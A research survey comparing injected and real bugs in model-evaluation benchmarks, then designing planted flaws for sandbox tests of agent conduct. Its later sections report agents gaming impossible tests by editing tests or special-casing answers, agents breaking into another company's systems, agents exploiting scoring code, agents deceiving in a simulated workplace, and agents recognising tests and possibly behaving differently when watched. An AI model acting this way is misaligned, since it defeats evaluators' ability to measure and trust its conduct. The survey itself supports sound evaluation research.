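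The test treats the pairs as independent, but they cover only 42 designs, and several models can miss the same deceptive bug, so the p-value understates the uncertainty. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for 9 of the missed real bugs and 4 of the missed mutants. Without it, the totals are 19 and 5 out of 462 each, so the gap doesn't depend on that model. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, though no single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for multiple tests.

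The correct versions were identical in both conditions. The models wrongly rejected 22% of them in one condition and 21% in the other, so they weren't simply more suspicious when they reviewed the mutants.

### Why the mutants were easier

Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible token, while a model's own mistake is part of code that it generated to look right. He didn't test this explanation, but his results for different mutation operators give it some support. Across all 50 designs with mutants, the models missed none of the 132 mutants that swapped "and" with "or". They missed 6 of the 120 that swapped the two outcomes of a choice:

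```
correct:  out = sel ? a : b
mutant:   out = sel ? b : a
```

The first line outputs `a` when `sel` is true and `b` otherwise, and the second does the reverse. Both look sensible, so a reviewer has to check the specification to know which is right. The miss rate for these mutants was 5.0%, close to the 5.6% for real bugs. A different mix of operators might have closed much of the gap.

Memorization could also have made the mutants easier for the models. Most of the designs came from VerilogEval, a public collection whose reference solutions may be in the models' training data. Each mutant differed from a reference solution by one small edit, so a model that had memorized the solution could have detected the edit. The real bugs were in separate implementations, where memorizing the reference would help less.

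The "real" bugs here are mistakes that Qwen2.5-Coder models made when asked to write a working module. They count as real faults by the definition used so far because nobody asked for a bug. But they come from one family of models and from modules of at most 134 lines, so the result may not apply to human engineers' mistakes.

The bugs came from a collection in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026), which studied repair instead of review. Given the specification, GPT-5.5 repaired 78 of 79 mutants (98.7%) and 81.5% of 260 model-written failures. The two sets covered different designs, and the failures came from designs that a model had already got wrong, so those designs may have been harder. GPT-5.5 also wrote a correct module from the specification alone 76.9% of the time, so a successful repair may be weak evidence of how hard the bug was to fix.

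The gap was wider when GPT-5.5 had no specification. It repaired 91.1% of the mutants and 57.3% of the failures, although its prompts for the mutants included a message from a checking tool. One likely reason is that a reversed comparison can look wrong even to someone who doesn't know what the code is for, whereas a misunderstanding of the task can produce code that is internally consistent.

Injected faults are not always easy to repair, however. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write edits that turn correct programs into faulty ones, using 10,310 pairs of accepted and rejected answers to programming problems, each pair by the same person. Thirteen open models repaired a smaller share of its 12,629 faulty programs than of the programs in three established benchmarks.

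The programs also differed between those benchmarks, so the faults may not explain the whole difference. Some other injected faults are very easy. Szalontai and colleagues report that in DebugBench, where GPT-4 wrote the bugs, 832 of the 1,414 faulty Python programs aren't valid Python, so the interpreter rejects them before running a line. Claude Sonnet 4 also repaired far more of SWE-smith's injected bugs than of BugPilot's accidental ones.

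### Missed bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud began with 120 designs, on which the models missed 118 supposed bugs. Six modules accounted for 59 of those misses. He inspected the six and found that their logic was correct and that they had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handles time.

Three of the modules contained an explicit delay, so the right value arrived after the test had checked for it. The other three differed from the reference only in how the simulation started. All twelve models had classified one of these three as correct, and the test was at fault.

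Before this audit, most models had missed 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, which made them look hard to detect. After Mahmud removed the three modules with delays, nine of the twelve models missed none of the remaining bugs. Two of the six misleading modules belonged to designs that also had a mutant, so leaving them in the matched comparison could have added up to 24 misses to the 28 for real bugs.

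Zhu and Ranawat found that a similar artefact could reverse a result. Giving GPT-5.5 the specification seemed to lower its repair rate on mutants from 75.9% to 64.6%. When they ignored the first clock cycle, the specification instead raised the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%.

Mislabeling affects real faults more than injected ones, because researchers usually have to infer a real fault from a failed test or a later repair. If they infer wrongly, a model that answers correctly appears to have missed a bug, and real faults look harder than they are.

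### A fall from 0.847 to 0.066

Labels are a much bigger problem in a comparison by Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They asked five models to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and scored the reviews with F1. The score depends on precision (the share of a model's comments that match a known bug) and recall (the share of known bugs that it finds):

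```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 scores only 0.18, so a high F1 requires both to be reasonably high. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on synthetic samples and 0.066 on real ones:

| | Synthetic samples | Real samples |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 50 |
| Source | 13 mutation operators and 8 code templates | Bug fixes from 8 open-source projects |
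| Median size | 5 lines | 117 lines |
| Source of the labels | The injection itself | The lines that each fix changed |
| F1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests greatly exaggerate what models can do and that the size of the change is the main predictor of success. Haiku's F1 was 0.657 for changes under 10 lines and 0.043 for those over 150.

But the effects of size and realism can't be separated in these samples. No synthetic change was longer than 40 lines, so all 48 changes over 50 lines were real. All 92 changes under 10 lines were synthetic, because the team required real ones to have at least 20. Only ten changes fell in between, and two of those were real. A graph of F1 against size therefore mostly compares real samples with synthetic ones.

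The labels for the real samples are also doubtful. The samples are pull requests that fixed bugs, not those that introduced them. Unless the team reversed the edits, which they don't mention doing, the models were looking for bugs in changes that had removed them, and a good reviewer might correctly find nothing wrong.

Each fix could also produce several labels, including some for unrelated tidying. Haiku's hits and misses over all 150 samples add up to 336 labels. If each of the 100 synthetic samples had one label, the 50 real samples had about 236, or nearly five each. Haiku made an average of two comments on each real sample, so even if every comment had matched a different label, its recall would have been about 0.42 and its F1 about 0.6.

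A second test by the same team helps show how much the labels matter. They ran Haiku on 50 pull requests from another benchmark, for which people had selected 136 comments that a good review should include. Its precision was 32.6% and its recall 41.2%, for an F1 of 0.364, more than five times its score on the first set of real samples. The projects and the judge also differed, but the result makes it hard to attribute most of the drop to real bugs being harder.

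A gap between 0.847 and 0.364 remains, and the synthetic samples were easier because they were short, repeated the same eight templates and each contained a single familiar mistake. To isolate the effect of injection, the team could have put mutants into the large real pull requests and had the same people label everything.

### Real bugs in the changes that introduced them

Two newer benchmarks trace each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, which avoids the problem of reviewing fixes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this for 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The best systems found about a third of them, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

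That third may be too low as a measure of real bugs in general, because each pull request had one known bug and comments that correctly identified a different one didn't count. But it may also be too high, because a language model had already removed bugs it classified as undetectable from the code change. All 174 bugs came from 11 Python projects, and 63 were in Django.

Models scored much higher on another benchmark. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made SWE-smith, built 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five most important comments, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

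The median change in these tasks was 189 lines, longer than in Kumar and colleagues' real samples, so models don't always fail on large real changes. But Opus 5 is a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, and it could search the whole project and run code. The 71.9% is a form of recall, which doesn't fall when a model makes incorrect comments, so it isn't comparable with an F1 score.

Yang and colleagues found that agents were less likely to catch bugs in larger, more varied changes and bugs that required reasoning about distant code. Every bug in the analysis was real, so this is good evidence that these features make review harder.

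Real bugs also varied in difficulty depending on when people found them. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. This 15-percentage-point gap is about four times the gap between mutants and real bugs in the hardware study. Whether injected bugs are as hard as real ones therefore depends partly on whether reviewers had missed the real ones.

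### Artificial vulnerabilities that were harder to repair

Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They gave 14 models vulnerable Java functions, with one attempt to repair each. The set contained 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial counterparts.

The artificial vulnerabilities came from earlier work in which CodeBERT, a small language model, altered the repaired code. CodeBERT produced thousands of candidates, but only about 4% made the same tests fail with the same errors as the original vulnerability. Garg and Degiovanni used only vulnerabilities from that 4%, so they were excellent imitations by the usual test-based standard.

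All 14 models nevertheless repaired a smaller share of them. The final two rows below leave out three vulnerabilities that no model could repair in any version:

| | Real | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired by Mistral 8x7B | 7 of 15 (47%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Repaired by GPT-4 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| Repaired by at least one model | 8 of 15 (53%) | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Successful attempts, all models | 70 of 210 (33%) | 43 of 574 (7%) |
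| At least one model, without the three | 8 of 12 (67%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Successful attempts, without the three | 70 of 168 (42%) | 43 of 252 (17%) |

The three vulnerabilities had ten, seven and six artificial versions, so they made up 23 of the 41 artificial cases but only 3 of the 15 real ones. Repairing one of them required a newer version of a library, which the models could not install because they could edit only a single function. Without these three, at least one model could repair a fairly similar share of the real and artificial cases. The success rate per attempt still differed by more than a factor of two, so the uneven mix explains only part of the result.

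The form of the artificial vulnerabilities may explain some of the rest. In one real case, a program inserted a user's text into a web address without checking for `..`, which can give access to a forbidden folder. Here is a simplified version:

```
original:    url = newUrl
fixed:       if hasDots(newUrl): reject
             url = newUrl
artificial:  if hasDots(name): reject
             url = newUrl
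```

The original bug is a missing check, and almost every model repaired it. The injected version has a check, but it examines the field's name instead of the finished address. A model with one attempt and no tests might treat the existing check as sufficient.

A small edit can therefore make a fault easier or harder for a model. A reversed comparison in a hardware module may stand out because everything around it is correct, while the correct code around a small edit in a security fix can make the function look safe. The two versions of the Java vulnerability failed the same tests in the same way but weren't equally easy to repair.

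### Memory of published fixes

The other likely explanation is that the real fixes were in the models' training data. Most of the 15 vulnerabilities had public identifiers dating from 2013 to 2019, and their fixes were public long before developers trained these models. In one case, all 14 models made the same two edits as the official fix, changing the encryption method and requiring a 128-bit authentication tag. The models may have memorized that fix, but both edits are also standard security advice.

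Similar patches are common in newer tests too. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' patches for C and C++ vulnerabilities with the developers' original repairs and found that, on average, 25% were extremely similar. Its similarity measure compares the edits and the surrounding program flow, and ignores comments and the wording of error messages.

*BenchChecker* explains that similarity alone can't prove a model remembered a fix, because the model may have worked out the obvious repair from the bug report. If a program reads past the end of a list, for example, there are only a few natural ways to add the missing check. A model may also remember the idea of a fix but write it differently.

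*BenchChecker* instead tests whether a model seems to have trained on a project and whether the fix was in the project's code by the training cutoff. When the researchers removed tasks that met both conditions, the ten leading systems' repair rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to below 40%). The effect declined from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on remembered fixes.

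The remaining tasks may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory, which could explain part of the fall. An old fix can pass this filter if developers later removed or rewrote it, and code that people keep rewriting may be more complicated than code they leave alone.

Private code is a cleaner test because models can't have trained on it. Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 review tasks from one company's private projects, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. But many more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project, so again the drop doesn't reflect memorization alone.

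*PatchBench* makes memorized patches less useful by moving old vulnerabilities into newer versions of their projects and altering the code around them. The top three agents still stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks, about the same as the 97.3% that one leading agent achieved on an earlier set of unmodified vulnerabilities. They evidently didn't need to recall an exact patch to stop the crash.

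However, stopping one crash is a low standard. When Shen and colleagues also tried related harmful inputs and checked that the program still worked normally, the same agents' success rate fell to roughly half. The crash test may have been too easy to reveal an effect of memory. Garg and Degiovanni used a similar test, so some of the repairs they counted as successful may also have been incomplete.

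*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) proposes a more direct experiment, in which the prompt points to the wrong part of the code. A model that has memorised the published fix should produce it anyway, while one that reasons from the prompt is more likely to try to repair the code at the false location. The same prompts could be used with artificial versions, which have no published fix to remember.

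What a model remembers from training can bias a comparison in either direction. It would make real vulnerabilities look easier in the Java study, because their repairs were public, and mutants look easier in the hardware study, because they were so close to public solutions. A fair comparison would use real bugs discovered after the models' training ended, put injected bugs into the same projects, and match the size of the surrounding changes. None of these studies does all three, so they don't support a general rule that injected bugs are easier or harder than real ones. The difficulty depends on how the fault was introduced, how much code surrounds it and whether the model has already seen the answer.

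## Planted flaws, misconfigurations and shortcuts in agent sandboxes

A flaw that is too easy to find inflates the score in a repair benchmark, but it can invalidate a sandbox test of an agent's conduct, because an agent that recognises the flaw as planted may behave differently.

### What a planted flaw has to do

Suppose an agent has to add a monthly report to a billing program, and the sandbox's builders leave an administrator's password in a settings file. The agent doesn't need the password to add the report.

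A password planted in a sandbox has to work. Otherwise, an agent that tries it gets an error message, and the builders never see what it would have done with the access. The agent also has to come across the file containing the password during ordinary work, without a hint in the instructions or a name like `admin_password_do_not_use`. It should not be able to tell from the password or the surrounding project that it is in a test.

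These requirements are hard to meet together. If the builders put the password in the one file the task requires, every agent will see it, but it will look staged. If they put it somewhere less obvious, many agents will never see it. Suppose 40 of 100 agents open the file containing the password and 10 of those use it. That is 10% of all runs, but 25% of the runs in which the agent had a choice. The other 60 runs aren't evidence of restraint, because those agents never saw the password.

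### Faults in code

Some agent evaluations already plant faults in source code, but they do so to test skill rather than conduct. According to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), Breakpoint, by Hariharan and colleagues, corrupts functions in real open-source projects and has agents repair them. An agent given a repair task knows from the start that something is broken. Builders who want to test conduct can't reveal the fault in this way.

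Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, planted weaknesses to test how models behave. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on test tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum and colleagues recreated the conditions with simulated services in closed environments. They divided the incident into four stages and ran each publicly available model 64 times per stage.

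To help readers judge the realism, the researchers list the known differences from the real incident. Their services are simpler than OpenAI's, all but one of the agents are simulated, and they had to guess what notes earlier agents had left. They warn that a simple environment gives an agent few things to try, so it may concentrate on the planted weaknesses and misbehave more often than it would in a real system. The list helps readers judge which way the results may be biased, but not by how much.

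### Comparing a sandbox with real work

A better check is to compare the sandbox with records of real work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. They planted no code flaw, but the method would also suit sandboxes that contain one.

Their test uses Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. The basic version often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The team therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends during normal use, and copied its tools and how it manages a conversation.

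They then collected transcripts of their own institute's work with Claude Code, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Three Claude models compared real and simulated transcripts in pairs and picked the one more likely to come from an evaluation. The best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

A score below chance can still show that the real and simulated transcripts differ, because a model that is right only 40% of the time over many pairs would be right 60% of the time if its answers were reversed. The real transcripts also came from one model at one organisation, so a simulation that matches them may not match work elsewhere.

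But when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage research, all three models rated the simulated transcripts as more like an evaluation than the real ones, often because the situations were sensitive and the stakes high. Souly and colleagues distinguish this suspicion, which comes from the task, from suspicion caused by an unconvincing environment. Better tools and more natural messages can make the environment more convincing, but the request will still be unusual.

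### The configuration mistakes people make

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a program whose code may be correct. Google's bug records showed that mutation tools are little help in creating misconfigurations, but field studies offer many real examples.

In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) examined 546 misconfigurations from a commercial storage system and four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% were parameter mistakes. Of these parameter mistakes, 38.1% to 53.7% broke a clear rule, such as a required format. The rest, roughly half, were legal values that were wrong for the situation.

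Yin and colleagues also found that 21.7% to 57.3% of the misconfigurations involved settings outside the failing system, sometimes on another machine. A sandbox with a single program and one settings file can't reproduce these.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, collected 772 more recent cases from online forums and official support channels:

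| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program can't get something it needs | 272 | The web server Apache tries to connect to a port where nothing is listening |
| The user misunderstands a setting | 259 | A user raises the upload limit in PHP, but the web server Nginx has its own lower limit |
| A setting breaks a rule | 171 | A user adds a semicolon after a value |
| Components don't fit together | 100 | Nginx needs a newer version of an encryption library |

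The counts add up to 802 rather than 772, so they can't be read as shares of the total. Still, misunderstood settings were clearly common, and 112 of the 259 failed without a crash or other obvious symptom.

One of the misunderstandings would make a believable security flaw. A user of the database MySQL wanted to turn off network connections and did so by disabling the two lines that set the network address and port. The file might have looked like this:

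```
# port = 3306
# bind-address = 127.0.0.1
```

MySQL ignored both lines because of the `#` signs and went back to its default network settings. `skip-networking` is the setting that turns connections off. Anyone reading the file can see what the user was trying to do and easily understand the mistake.

These records probably contain too few of the misconfigurations that matter most for conduct tests. Liu and colleagues included a case only if someone had asked for help and accepted an answer. People ask for help when something stops working, but a setting that gives everyone too much access doesn't break anything, so it can go unnoticed until someone looks for it. Liu and colleagues mention a misconfigured Microsoft cloud email server that exposed the data of 20,600 accounts without password protection.

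### Injecting configuration errors

*ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) describes a tool that generates configuration errors automatically. It draws on a psychological theory in which about 60% of human errors are slips, 30% come from applying a familiar rule in the wrong place and 10% come from faulty reasoning about something new. The tool imitates slips by, for example, replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. It can also drop, repeat or move whole settings and, for some systems, break rules that administrators are known to get wrong.

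Keller and colleagues injected typos and deleted settings in three programs, and then ran simple tests on any program that started:

| Result | MySQL | Postgres | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors injected | 327 | 98 | 120 |
| The program caught the error at startup | 270 (83%) | 76 (78%) | 46 (38%) |
| A later test failed | 1 | 0 | 6 (5%) |
| Nobody noticed | 56 (17%) | 22 (22%) | 68 (57%) |

An error that stops a program from starting is a poor choice for a conduct test, because the agent sees it immediately and has to fix it. It is also unlikely to survive in a system that people use every day. The errors in the last row are better candidates, but some have no effect. For instance, Apache and Postgres ignore capitalisation in setting names, so a typo that changes only the case of a letter is the configuration version of an equivalent mutant.

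Other errors in that row have a real effect. MySQL ignored the final zero in `1M0` and read it as one megabyte, although the administrator probably meant `10M`. The database would start normally with a tenth of the intended memory. Postgres was stricter with a similar typo. When 153600 became 15600, it shut down and reported that the value had to be at least 16 times another setting.

These programs have changed since 2008, so a builder would have to test each error on the current version. Keller and colleagues also concede that simulated errors may be less realistic than those real administrators make. A random typo can be a mistake that a person would make but that nobody would leave in place for a year.

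Legal but mistaken settings are therefore the most promising ones to copy. In another case worth copying, a user edited Apache's main settings file without realising that a second file overrode it. An agent that reads only the main file would misjudge how the server behaves, as the user did. Typos that fail silently can work too. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a misspelled name made the automation server Jenkins switch from encrypted to unencrypted connections.

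The largest group in Liu and colleagues' collection, 178 of 272 cases, is riskier to copy. In these cases, a setting pointed to something that didn't exist, such as a missing file. This mistake is ordinary, but in a sandbox it can make the task impossible, and impossible tasks make agents suspicious.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues made tasks impossible on purpose, in order to see whether agents would take a shortcut. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In one task, the agent has to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, two multiples of 3 qualify, 12 and 18:

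```
original test:  count(10, 20, 3) == 2
planted test:   count(10, 20, 3) == 3
```

A correct program fails the planted test, but an agent can pass it by editing the test, writing a special case for those three numbers or using some other trick. The instructions give the description priority over the tests and forbid changes to the tests, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

"One-off" tasks change a single expected answer. "Conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add a contradictory copy, so the same call must return, for example, both 2 and 3. There are 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

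A language model wrote the changes, so some didn't work. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team ran the altered tests on the official fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any tests that either version passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The contest problems had no standard solutions to check against.

The check can miss a legitimate way to pass. In one published example, the task is to make an error message name a missing attribute, `random_attr`, instead of the property that needed it, `prop`. The planted tests only search for both names anywhere in the message, so "no attribute random_attr, needed by prop" would pass and arguably satisfy the task. The check won't reveal this problem if neither the official fix nor the old code produces such a message. Some of the passes that Zhong and colleagues count as cheating may therefore be legitimate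 solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Agents had more tools for the SWE-bench tasks than for the contest problems, so the type of problem may not explain the whole difference.

The one-off changes look more like real mistakes, because a developer can miscount or forget to update an expected answer after changing the program. Two contradictory tests side by side are harder to explain, because no version of the program could have passed both. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the tasks were impossible, but not whether the agents took the contradictions for ordinary mistakes. So it is unclear whether GPT-5 cheated less on the conflicting tasks because they looked staged or because the contradiction was easier to notice.

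The instructions mattered even more in some cases. With a looser prompt, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting contest problems. With instructions to look for flawed tests, stop and explain them, the rate fell to 1%. For o3, another OpenAI model, it fell from over 85% to 33%. The strict prompt makes the rules clearer, but it also warns the agent about the flaw. A low rate may mean only that the agent can act on a warning, not that it would report a bad test without one.

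Letting agents hand a SWE-bench task over to a person also helped. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Human developers can usually ask a colleague about a broken test. A sandbox without that option measures what an agent does when it is stuck, which may not predict what it does at work.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

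Some benchmarks contain shortcuts by accident. Each SWE-bench task starts from a copy of a public project from before its developers fixed a bug. In 2025, users discovered that some copies still contained later commits, so an agent could look up future changes to the code. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to hide these commits, but their code for doing so contained a real fault, which they have since fixed.

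NIST looked for this behaviour in transcripts from SWE-bench Verified. It found some cases where Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits, but none where the model had viewed the official fix for its task. It also found that o3 had read a newer version of the code, and identified no other model that had solved a task this way.

These cases are harder to judge than a pass on an impossible test, where the contradiction is planted and the instructions forbid the shortcut. Developers read a project's history all the time, and an agent may open a later commit without knowing that the benchmark's designers meant to hide it. Accidental shortcuts are more natural than planted ones, but the designers don't know they are there, so they can't plan how to score them or count the agents that had a chance to use them.

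Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured the effect of accidental shortcuts by removing them. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked network access except for package downloads. It then reran two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and compared the scores with those from the standard set-up. Any drop may overstate the effect of shortcuts, because project history and online documentation also help with honest work. Cursor says this is one reason it prefers tests built from private code, where agents can keep their normal tools.

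Removing the commit history can also make a sandbox less convincing. A large, mature project with only one commit looks odd, and an agent can't use the history to find out when a planted flaw entered the code.

### What makes agents suspect a test

In Slocum and colleagues' reproduction, agents often wrote that their task might be artificial. Many of the tasks were impossible, for example because a file was missing or the agent had no internet access to fetch the data. Agents most often guessed that the researchers were testing whether the agent would make up an answer. Some thought the test was of ability or creative problem-solving, and a few suspected it was of alignment, meaning whether they would behave as their developers intended.

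*Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 agent runs for signs of evaluation awareness. Most matches for its broadest search terms were false alarms, such as references to a "supervisor" program that was part of the task. The clear cases were concentrated in runs of a Gemini Pro model where the permitted way to finish the task was blocked. The search didn't cover encrypted reasoning, so it could have missed cases.

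Small inconsistencies can have the same effect. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which five agents assign staff to tasks over a chat system. Four agents act for members of a project team and one acts for their manager. Two team members privately refuse to work with a third, and their agents face repeated questions about why. In 70 runs, 90 of the 350 agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because its clock moved forward whenever they used a tool.

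Of the 90, 73 speculated about the situation's purpose and 58 doubted the people, the company or the data, often after noticing an odd detail. One agent wondered whether one such detail was a clue or "just a scenario-writing quirk". An odd message or timestamp can therefore reveal that a scenario is staged, even if the planted information is believable.

The 26% depends heavily on which models were tested. DeepSeek V4 Flash suspected a test in 74% of cases and Kimi K3 in 2%, and two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents. The figure also depends on what counts as suspicion. An initial scan flagged 140 agents, but many of the flagged sentences, such as "I'm event-driven", only described accurately how the agents' world worked.

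Souly and colleagues found similar differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. These studies differ in their tasks, models, definitions and how much of the reasoning researchers could see, so they don't establish a general rate of evaluation awareness.

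### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Slocum and colleagues suggest that when an agent suspects it is being tested, it may try harder to get around restrictions if it thinks the test measures ability, and may hold back if it thinks the test measures alignment. In one run, the open model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in a constructed test of ability, then tried solutions outside the scope of the task.

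In a more direct example from another part of the reproduction, some agents obtained the code that scored them and concluded that they would earn points by asking other agents for help, which was the misconduct the researchers were trying to measure. Slocum and colleagues left these runs out of their results.

They don't think awareness is the main reason for the misbehaviour in their tests, but this is a judgement, because they don't report how often agents misbehaved with and without signs of suspicion. In *Instrumental Choices*, the clear cases of awareness usually occurred alongside a refusal or a safe way of finishing the task. Awareness may not have caused the good behaviour, because a blocked path could have prompted both the suspicion and the refusal.

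Taraz and colleagues did compare suspicious agents with others. Among the agents for the two people who refused to work with their colleague, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test made false or misleading claims (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Most of the gap probably comes from the mix of models, since DeepSeek models made up 31 of the 41. Within those models, the results went in opposite directions:

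| Model | Deceptive when it suspected a test | Deceptive when it showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 of 15 | 4 of 5 |

The numbers rule out a large effect in this scenario but not a modest one. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any model, suspicious or not, so their study can't settle the question for sabotage.

Agents can also suspect a test when their actions have real consequences. Slocum and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents recognised ExploitGym, a well-known public evaluation, during the incident at Hugging Face. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AISI report on a separate incident, in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while dealing with real people on the internet. If agents are just as suspicious in real work, a sandbox that arouses some suspicion may still be a fair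 guide to how they behave there.

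## How to choose a planted flaw and test its credibility

No known study has planted a flaw in an agent's sandbox, checked that the agent couldn't tell it from a real one, and compared how the agent treated the two. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, usually for other purposes such as testing repair tools. The procedure for combining them into a conduct test is inferred, as is most of the advice about how an agent would react.

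### One missing check, made three ways

Broken access control means that a program lets people see or change things they have no right to. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, illustrate it with a web page that gives any logged-in customer any invoice, as long as the customer supplies its number. Suppose a small web service has this correct version:

```
view_invoice(number, user):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
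    if invoice.account != user.account: return "not found"
    return invoice
```

An operator change turns `!=` into `==`. For fix reversal, suppose the developers originally forgot the line with the check and added it after a complaint. Undoing that repair deletes the line again. For the accidental version, an agent gets the task of adding PDF downloads and writes a new function without any check:

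```
download_invoice(number, user):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    return make_pdf(invoice)
```

The three versions fail in different ways:

| Version | Owner views invoice | Another customer views it | Another customer downloads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Invoice | Not found | No such page |
| Operator change | Not found (wrong) | Invoice (wrong) | No such page |
| Fix reversal | Invoice | Invoice (wrong) | No such page |
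| Agent's slip | Invoice | Not found | PDF (wrong) |

The operator change locks all customers out of their own invoices, so a customer would probably complain within a day. Replacing the condition with `false` would have exactly the same effect as reversing the fix, but the code would look like a disabled check.

This comparison is inference, apart from the behaviour in the first table:

| | Operator change | Fix reversal | Agent's slip |
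|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One character's difference in a visible check | One missing line | A new feature, most of it sound |
| Behaviour | Breaks ordinary use as well as security | Matches the old fault, unless later code interferes | Leaks invoices only through the new page |
| Distribution | Probably rare in working software | Happened at least once | Depends on which model wrote the feature |
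| Likely response | Easy to notice | Depends partly on memory of the fix | Harder to find in a longer change |
| Risk that a model knows the fix | Low, but it may know the correct code | High if the project is public | Low, because nobody has published a fix |

The agent's slip looks like the best starting point for a conduct test, with a reversed fix from private code as the main alternative. But a test builder can't produce a slip on demand. When a new feature broke no tests, Sonwane and colleagues asked the agent to keep changing the code until one failed. Forgetting the account check in a new function breaks no existing test, so their method would miss the kind of mistake the conduct test needs.

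A builder would instead have to request the feature repeatedly and try to break into each result. If the model omits the check in one run out of 20, the builder needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one result without it.

### The claim and the records

The builder should first write down the claim that the test must support, which here could be "An agent that reads a function with a missing account check, while doing other work, reports the problem." The other work might be adding a date filter to the invoice list, whose code is in the same file. A claim about how well agents find flaws during a security audit would need a different design, with the function hidden among many others.

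It also helps to decide in advance how similar the results for planted and real flaws must be. For example, the builder might accept a difference of up to ten percentage points in how often agents report each kind. Choosing the limit after seeing the results makes it too easy to call any difference small.

The next step is to choose the type of flaw from real records. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects. Fifteen were like the invoice example, where a user can reach something that belongs to someone else. Ten involved a more general missing permission check, and five were of other types. A builder who needs six flaws could match these proportions by using three of the first type, two of the second and one of another type.

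*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides another 46 flaws from six web applications, with a working attack for each flaw. Like other records of repairs, both collections leave out flaws that nobody has found. To choose a realistic size for the PDF feature, the builder would also have to trace similar flaws back to the changes that introduced them.

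A flaw's placement is harder to copy in a small service. The applications Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes, which are the addresses and actions a web program responds to. When they asked an agent to audit each project without further guidance, it found three of the 30 flaws. It had up to 200 turns but used an average of 59, usually because it treated the audit as finished. An agent would probably do much better on a service with a dozen routes, so a high detection rate there would be weak evidence of how well it audits large projects.

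The surrounding code also determines whether the missing check is a flaw. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same function would be correct if customers were supposed to share their invoices. The service therefore needs other functions that compare accounts, so a careful reader can infer the rule without a comment stating it.

### Confirming that the flaw works

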